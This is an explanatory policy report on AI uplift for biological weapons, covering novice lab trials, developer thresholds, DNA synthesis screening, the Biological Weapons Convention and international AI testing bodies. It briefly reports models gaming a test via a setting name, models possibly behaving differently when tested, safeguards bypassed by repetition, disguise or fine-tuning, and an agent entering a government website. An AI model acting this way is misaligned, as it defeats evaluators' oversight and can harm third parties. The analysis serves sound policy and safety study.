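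On either route, an attacker has to get through four stages:

- Planning means choosing an aim and working out what it requires. The evidence of uplift is strongest here, though it comes from written and computer-based tests.
- Acquisition means obtaining equipment and regulated materials. Anthropic's own trials found that Claude gave notable help with this, but they were small and participants only wrote plans.
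- Production is the laboratory work. One large trial has tested part of it, without a clear result.
- Release means spreading the agent. Public experiments on AI uplift have barely touched this stage, and it is hard to see how one could do so safely.

Help from AI matters most at the stage where an attacker is most likely to fail. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of getting through everything else, a model that made the planning perfect would only raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. A model that instead raised the 1% chance to 10% would raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 5%.

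### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

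Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A new trial would need more than 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

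Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Under their statistical model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They ran this analysis only because the planned one had too few successes to be informative, which is a reason to trust the pooled estimate less.

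There were other signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people who used them more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

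Newer models may help more than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues note that some newer biology systems make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the tasks without help, so the trial may overstate a beginner's chance of success, even though it may also understate what current models add.

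### What written tests measure

The results are very different for tasks that need no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on paper or on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with scores from specialists, the beginners with AI did better than the specialists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

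The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, according to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on a set of 322 such questions, while 36 experts had averaged 22.1%.

The scoring makes that gap look larger than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every true one and no false ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). At 91% per statement, that rises to about 57%. So the experts could have judged most individual statements correctly and still received their average score.

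The test also leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that *Virology Capabilities Test* scores measure practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and come from experts, who know which details matter. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions OpenAI used, is trying to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful abilities.

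Models don't beat experts on every written test. On OpenAI's short-answer test about errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% needed to rank in the top fifth of the scientists tested.

### How developers rate their own models

Both companies have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic (2026) calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological".

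| Company | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for new weapons | Rating in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering without people | GPT-6 Astra: treated as High, not Critical |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for someone with a basic technical background | CB-2: replacing scarce human expertise | Claude Opus 5.5: treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |

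Anthropic took its first precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education make biological weapons. The following month, OpenAI executives said they expected their models to reach High soon, according to Fortune (2025), and in July the company began treating one of its models as High. Hong and colleagues' trial included Opus 4. The result suggests that any help the model gave beginners was modest, but the trial was too small to show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary.

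OpenAI based Astra's High rating partly on four written tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra scored above the warning level on three, but OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy to be useful. It also says further laboratory studies could change the rating.

OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to assess Astra against the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all of them. The pass marks are preliminary and draw on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI is retiring an older test in which some versions of the model used the name of a computer setting to work out how many answers were correct.

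According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

But Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to such people without meeting the new threshold. Opus 5.5 may therefore be useful to an expert even though it was found to be below CB-2.

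### Who has checked the ratings?

Outsiders have contributed to the tests, but the companies choose the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. SecureBio wrote OpenAI's virology questions, and outside scientists supplied unpublished data for the newer tests. In its summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites METR's outside tests of the model's ability to do AI research but names no outside organisation that tested the model's biological abilities. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

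An outside audit might have caught a serious failure earlier. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs meant to reveal misuse. Anthropic later used a model to search the roughly 133 million exchanges, and staff read the 62 most worrying ones that had no obvious explanation. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic's first risk report had overlooked these platforms.

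### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. People who see it as the main barrier can point to the trial, in which about 94% of participants failed the core tasks even though they had the right materials. They can also point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, whose attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 is not known to have killed anyone. In their view, better advice does little for someone who lacks materials, manual skill and months of practice.

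Like the sceptics, OpenAI thinks that laboratory skill is one of the main barriers for beginners. Unlike them, it treats a model's ability to diagnose failed experiments as a sign that the model could lower that barrier. A model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. An attacker with such help might notice mistakes that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists missed.

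The trial gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. Some supposedly tacit skills may therefore be easier to learn than experts think. But far fewer people managed the later tasks, with or without AI. Materials are a separate barrier that advice alone cannot remove, especially where suppliers check their customers. The evidence so far fits a modest effect on skill better than no effect or a dramatic one, though it is of little use for judging models released since the trial.

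### Does biology favour the attacker?

Amodei thinks attackers have a stronger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. The main reason is that a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to protect people one at a time. If cases double every week, 100 cases become more than 800,000 in 13 weeks. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, but regulators first authorised Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Health workers then had to inject billions of people.

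This advantage begins only after an attacker has made and released a working weapon, which seems to be the hardest part. It is also much smaller for agents such as anthrax, which rarely pass from person to person. A contagious agent could infect the attacker's own side, which gives most states a strong reason not to use one, though that risk might not deter a group that wants to kill indiscriminately. AI can help defenders design vaccines sooner, but testing, making and giving them will still take time.

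### Refusals in closed and open-weight models

A closed model can have several layers of protection. The model may refuse, a separate filter may block the conversation, and the company may close the account. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, or 90% if its refusals count as correct, so it refused about 16 of them. Most of these protections also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic restricts some biology work on Opus 5.5 because the same knowledge could help someone cause harm.

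These layers of protection often fail. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses from models available in 2025. Newer models' safeguards are probably harder to bypass, but a filter offers no protection if nobody has switched it on, as the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed.

A company that runs a closed model can at least look for misuse and respond. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic's report describes five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function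 research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. These cases do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, and only Anthropic has the full records.

Developers cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model in this way, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. Özcan and colleagues say that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Even without retraining, DeepSeek V4-Pro complied in the British cyber tests when the testers repeated requests it had refused. OpenAI's models were much harder to trick into giving cyber help, though neither result necessarily applies to biology.

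Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If the lag is similar in biology, people can already download models about as capable as the one that led Anthropic to tighten its protections in May 2025. Open-weight models would then match today's closed models, whose effect in the laboratory is still unclear, during 2027.

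## What would joint protection against biological misuse involve?

The first step in joint protection would be for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they ship and to whom. Many already do this voluntarily, but neither the United States nor China requires it of every seller. Governments could also limit access to the most dangerous biological data and AI models, and warn each other sooner about outbreaks. The treaty that bans biological weapons can do little to enforce these measures because it has no inspectors.

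### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a group of AI executives, biologists and former security officials published a letter asking American legislators to make synthesis screening compulsory. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026), which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories that week. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta among them. The heads of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims made for AI.

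They asked for the following:

- Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, would check each request for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate.
- They would keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got through.
- Congress would pass a law in its current session. Any state that wanted its own rules would base them on existing federal and industry guidelines.

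The letter's signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", said that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI, and proposed no rules for AI developers. The press made them sound more alarmed about AI than they were. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported that they had warned that AI was making bioweapons too easy to create. The news site Semafor said they had called for laws to stop people using AI to make bioweapons.

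That suits the developers, because DNA companies would bear nearly all the cost. But screening also works whichever model a customer has used, so people who disagree about open-weight models can both support it. The letter's signers include the head of policy at EleutherAI, which publishes such models.

Some DNA companies would also gain, because a legal duty to screen would end the advantage of competitors that don't. The founder of Aclid, which sells screening services, also signed. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of legislating.

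Three weeks after the letter, Democratic senator Ossoff (2026) quoted it to Kratsios. By then, Kratsios's White House office was more than ten months late with new screening rules.

### How a company screens an order

A typical check has four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Companies need an agreed list for this. The American framework of 2024 used the government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins for domestic orders and its export control list for foreign ones, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.
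2. The company checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the order fits its work.
3. If the software flags the sequence or the customer looks doubtful, a trained employee reviews the order and may ask what it is for.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, so screening software raises false alarms. Suppose a company gets 100,000 orders, one of which is dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 300 hours of work, and a reviewer who has just cleared 500 harmless orders may clear the next one too quickly.

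A customer could also split an order between several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Investigators can use records to reconstruct the order afterwards. To stop it in time, companies would have to share information about orders before shipping, which they are reluctant to do because orders reveal what their customers are working on.

The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer can check the buyer at the point of sale, but it has to build the sequence check into the machine. Some laboratories want to work offline to protect their secrets, which makes it harder to keep the check up to date. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

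Researchers have found gaps in screening software and worked with providers to fix them. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that screening needs a permanent maintenance budget, because software that passes a test today may fail one next year.

Regular tests can show whether the software is keeping up. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a monthly test with three partners since August 2025. Each test has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 don't count towards the score. Without the harmless ones, a company could get full marks by flagging everything. NIST receives only anonymised results, so it can follow the industry's progress but can't identify a careless company.

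### The buyer who can choose

If companies screen 90% of orders, a buyer who picks a supplier at random will be screened nine times in ten. But a buyer who knows which supplier doesn't screen can order there and avoid the check. Raising the share to 99% would make no difference to that buyer as long as one such supplier remained.

How well screening works depends on how many companies do it, whether buyers know which ones do, and what happens after a refusal. Suppose one company in ten doesn't screen orders and an attacker has to guess which. If a refusal leads to a visit from the police, the attacker gets one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, but if it has no consequences, the attacker can keep trying.

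Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, want to preserve this uncertainty. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets four targets for 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity" about which companies might let an order through. The others are for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for legitimate customers to go on getting DNA cheaply and easily. If 80% of companies screened and caught 90% of the dangerous orders they received, they would stop 72% of those placed with companies at random. That is a large reduction, but it depends on attackers not knowing which companies are likely to let an order through.

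The biggest gene synthesis companies have screened orders for years. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Members include two companies with Chinese roots, BGI and GenScript. Firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity now screen voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk.

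ChinaTalk's figure of 34% for China is a share of companies, not of the DNA they make. A giant company and a two-person reseller each count once, and the result depends on whether resellers are included. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of the world's orders go to China, or that those orders go unscreened. For judging the risk, it would be more useful to know how many small companies, in China or elsewhere, ship orders without screening them.

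### What American law requires

The US government has asked companies to screen nucleic acid orders since 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how its voluntary guidance became a condition of federal research funding under President Biden. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the resulting framework, which dates from April 2024. They took a year and a half to do so.

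The DNA screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026. Companies would then have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the change, the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Companies therefore had to guess what to prepare for.

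The replacement came on 5 November and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out its main terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
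- Certified suppliers must verify their customers, run every order of 50 or more genetic letters through software that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use has to meet conditions that NIST has checked.
- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

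NIST will also test suppliers and screening software by simulating attacks, whereas the old framework relied largely on companies to attest to their own compliance. The tests should make it much harder to comply only on paper, but NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

The weakness is that the policy reaches only people who take federal research money, and an attacker is unlikely to be one of them. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to. The policy may also reduce the uncertainty that Monrad and colleagues want to preserve, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who sees the list can look for companies that aren't on it. Some of those companies will screen anyway, so the list would be an unreliable guide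 to which suppliers don't.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would close much of the gap. It directs the commerce secretary to write binding regulations. These would cover every provider that sells to American customers and include audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* notes that the bill exempts clearly harmless material. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, see the bill as a first step towards fixing the wider problem that nobody in the US government is clearly accountable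 for overseeing biological risks.

August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan have sponsored a House bill that ChinaTalk describes as narrower. In November NTI urged Congress to reconcile the Senate and House versions and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The signatories of the June letter wanted a law before then.

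### Rules elsewhere, and how far American rules reach

| Place | Rule | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States, now | Funding policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded buyers |
| United States, proposed | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Every provider selling to American customers |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Under the proposal, sellers of higher-risk synthetic DNA and of benchtop machines |
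| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary |
| China | No national screening mandate | Nobody, though some large companies choose to |

China could probably mandate screening quickly. According to ChinaTalk, parts of China's Biosecurity Law could already support a mandate, and checking customers, the hardest part of screening, is easier for a state that already verifies the identity of most of its population. Those identity checks may worry foreign researchers.

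Hopkins expects the American market to spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules. This should work well for a European company with many customers in Boston, but it would not affect a supplier that sells only in its own region. Some Chinese companies would also have less reason to seek certification, because their best American customers may be unable to buy from them anyway. A US law of December 2025 restricts federal spending on biotechnology from firms that the US government considers a security concern.

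The United States also cannot rely on catching dangerous orders of synthetic DNA at the border, because a tube of it looks like any other laboratory sample. Border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

A common standard would let a company satisfy several governments with one screening system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for short synthetic strands in 2020 and one for genes and genomes in 2024. A third part, on how to screen sequences, is only under consideration. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, offers companies free screening software called the Common Mechanism and has worked with Chinese experts and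 companies. Free software makes screening less expensive, but companies still have to pay people to investigate the sequences it flags.

Some 40 countries and the EU already coordinate their export controls on pathogens, toxins and related equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body that has kept common lists of these items since the early 1990s. China and Russia are not members, though China has its own export controls. The lists give companies in different countries a shared starting point for DNA screening, but they name known organisms, so they are less help with something new.

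### The objections to screening

ChinaTalk argues that screening DNA orders costs too little to slow biotechnology down. Ordering DNA takes days, while developing a drug takes years, and large companies probably wouldn't have adopted screening voluntarily if it seriously hurt their business. But it also says that smaller suppliers can undercut the large ones by skipping the checks. Both can be true if margins are thin, but then the cost matters most to small companies, which have fewer orders to spread a reviewer's salary across. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calculated that each £1 spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 in losses. This ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, neither of which is well known.

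Scientists worry more about delay and suspicion. A reviewer can easily verify a professor at a famous university. A two-person start-up, a community laboratory or a new institute in a poorer country has fewer documents to show, and its orders may wait for weeks. The Hindustan Times article suggests that India could help laboratories across the Global South maintain biosecurity safeguards affordably, as it has done with digital identity and payments. A trusted local body could vouch for customers unknown to reviewers abroad, although other countries would need to check that it was vetting them properly.

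Screening also raises problems of secrecy. A drug company's orders can reveal a product years before it applies for a patent, and the new American policy would have suppliers keep them for eight years. Foreign customers may dislike flagged orders going to agencies such as the FBI. Encryption helps with part of this. SecureDNA, one of NIST's partners, has a system that can check a sequence while it is encrypted. The list of dangerous sequences is harder to handle. Publishing it in full would show attackers which sequences are dangerous, but if only NIST can see it, other governments have to take its contents on trust.

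### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 members. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins except in types and amounts that have a peaceful purpose.

Cheating is hard to prove because the ban depends on purpose. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, and a small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large one within days, so inspectors have a harder task than those who count chips or warheads. The Soviet Union had been a member of the convention since it took effect. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the victims and found that they formed a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times article.

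Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Members are now supposed to exchange yearly declarations, but many don't submit them and nobody verifies the ones that are submitted. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the council voted down its request for an investigation.

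In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening it, with verification as one of the subjects. The group works by consensus. At a round of talks in December 2024, members could not agree even to create two modest bodies, one to follow scientific advances and one to organise assistance, so inspections are unlikely.

President Trump offered a different approach in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say how it would work. Such a system could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for activity that doesn't match what a state has declared. It would raise many false alarms, as DNA screening does, and checking them would require site visits, which the convention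 gives nobody the right to make. Other states would want to know who had trained the system and on what data. A separate US–China ban on biological weapons made with AI would face the same difficulties.

### Controlled access to data and models

Governments could also control the genetic data used to train specialised biological models. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Arc had earlier left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 model. But anyone who has the missing data can train an open-weight model further, so leaving them out protects people only while they are hard to find.

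Most known virus sequences have been public for years, so controls would do more good applied to new data, such as laboratory measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers would apply to a committee, naming their project and institution. If approved, they would work on a secure computer from which nobody can copy the data. To protect patients' privacy, the US National Institutes of Health already asks scientists to apply for access to much of its human genetic data.

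Developers can restrict models in a similar way. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, only through a website, and later gave the weights to academic researchers who applied for them. The reasons were partly commercial, but the example shows that there are options between publishing a model and withholding it entirely. More generally, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers widen access to a model only as tests show that they can do so safely.

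All this works only if other countries take part, because one unrestricted copy of a dataset on any server makes every other country's access committee pointless. Existing American measures don't address that problem. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two bills of September 2026 that would protect biological data from theft but would not set rules for who may use it. The research policy that the White House approved in July, set out in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), deals with experiments. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health is quoted as counting foreign research without proper oversight among the work too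 risky to pursue. That position could give foreign partners a reason to improve their oversight, or it could end the collaboration.

NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, the main international forum on the subject. More than 35 experts joined the forum in a statement calling for safeguards on biological AI tools, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI wants funders of biology to consider safety when awarding grants. This may be the most practical measure, since many biological models come from university laboratories that depend on grants. The forum has also started a working group on testing AI models' biological abilities, with experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States, but the group can't require anyone to use its methods.

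Restrictions prevent some useful research. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of layered biosecurity measures, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she hopes biological models will speed up treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Scientists outside the approved institutions might develop some of those treatments. The case for controls is therefore strongest for a small amount of unusually dangerous data and weakens as the restricted category grows.

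### Finding an outbreak sooner

Disease surveillance helps even if every earlier safeguard fails, and it helps with natural outbreaks too. Laboratories can look for new pathogens in hospital samples, sewage and wastewater from aircraft. If cases double every week, a country that detects an outbreak three weeks sooner has an eighth as many cases when it starts to respond.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But honest reporting can harm a country's economy. When scientists in South Africa announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. A government that expects similar bans has a reason to delay its report by waiting for another test.

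Countries also want something in return for their samples. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the WHO around the start of 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the terms for exchanging samples and vaccines to a later annex. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026, so warnings sent to the WHO may now take longer to reach the US government.

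## Which bodies could set common tests, report incidents and enforce rules?

National institutes already test AI models together, but most need the developer's consent. The European Union has broad legal powers over frontier models, but no world body has any. Britain hopes the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, will agree on common principles in November 2027.

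Cyber and biological risks both require someone to test models, collect reports of serious incidents and act on the results.

| Job | What exists in late 2026 | Who can compel whom |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models to a common standard | National institutes, some of which run joint exercises | The EU can demand access to models offered there; most other institutes rely on consent |
| Reporting serious incidents | Legal duties in the EU and California, plus voluntary disclosure | The EU and California can compel large developers to report to them |
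| Acting on the results | EU orders and fines, and American export controls | The EU can restrict a model in its own market; the United States can cut off foreign users |

### Ten members and three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

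The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out shared methods on one of Meta's open-weight models. They found that the results could change with small differences in method or with the company hosting the model. The second covered two open-weight models in ten languages and showed that safeguards worked better in some languages than others.

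*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. Every member except the United States took part. Britain led the cybersecurity work. Singapore led the rest, which gave two models 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages.

Making the results comparable took a lot of work. Some existing tests used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, but its responses could vary each time, so the institutes wrote fixed versions of the tools by hand. They also had to decide how much of each tool's code to translate, and people had to check the verdicts of the AI models that judged the agents.

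These exercises are only weak evidence that institutes in different countries would get the same result. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests itself, while most of the others checked the output in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran variations. Giving several institutes the same model and question, and having each work alone, would be more informative.

### Why two testers can disagree about one model

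The number of attempts alone can change a score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, a tester who allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89%.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers several other causes of disagreement:

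- A clearer prompt can raise a score. But a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt on the questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, the guide suggests adjusting on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results on the rest.
- Models usually do better when testers let them reason for longer. Agents also depend on their tools and on how much time they get.
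- Companies that host the same model may compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once.
- Scores on dangerous tasks also depend on whether the tester leaves the model's safeguards on.

A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, so a common standard has to require testers to publish their settings along with their scores. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive cyber and biological test material. Withholding it is sensible, but it makes the cyber and biological results, which matter most here, the hardest for outsiders to check.

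The guide also does not cover agent testing in depth, attempts to break through safeguards, or experiments on whether a model helps people. It would therefore give little guidance to an institute that wanted to repeat work that earlier sections relied on, such as AISI's attacks on simulated networks or the laboratory trial with beginners. The network plans to work on agents next.

Testers first need access to the model. Britain's institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, but AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic later withheld its latest model from the institute. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to test each other's public models.

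### Who hears about an incident?

EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines for companies that sign it, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California also requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But if an incident has victims in another country, neither law ensures that country's government will hear about it.

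An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, and Australia's prime minister told the public in September. AI Safety Asia (2026), which held a session on such crises at the New Delhi summit, describes a harder case, in which a system operates in one country, runs on servers in another and affects a third. The group argues that governments know how to cooperate in a crisis, but that the people who evaluate AI systems lack working channels for contacting one another.

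In aviation, the country where a serious accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. A similar rule for AI could require whichever government first learns of a serious incident to notify the countries where the developer, the data centre and the victims are located.

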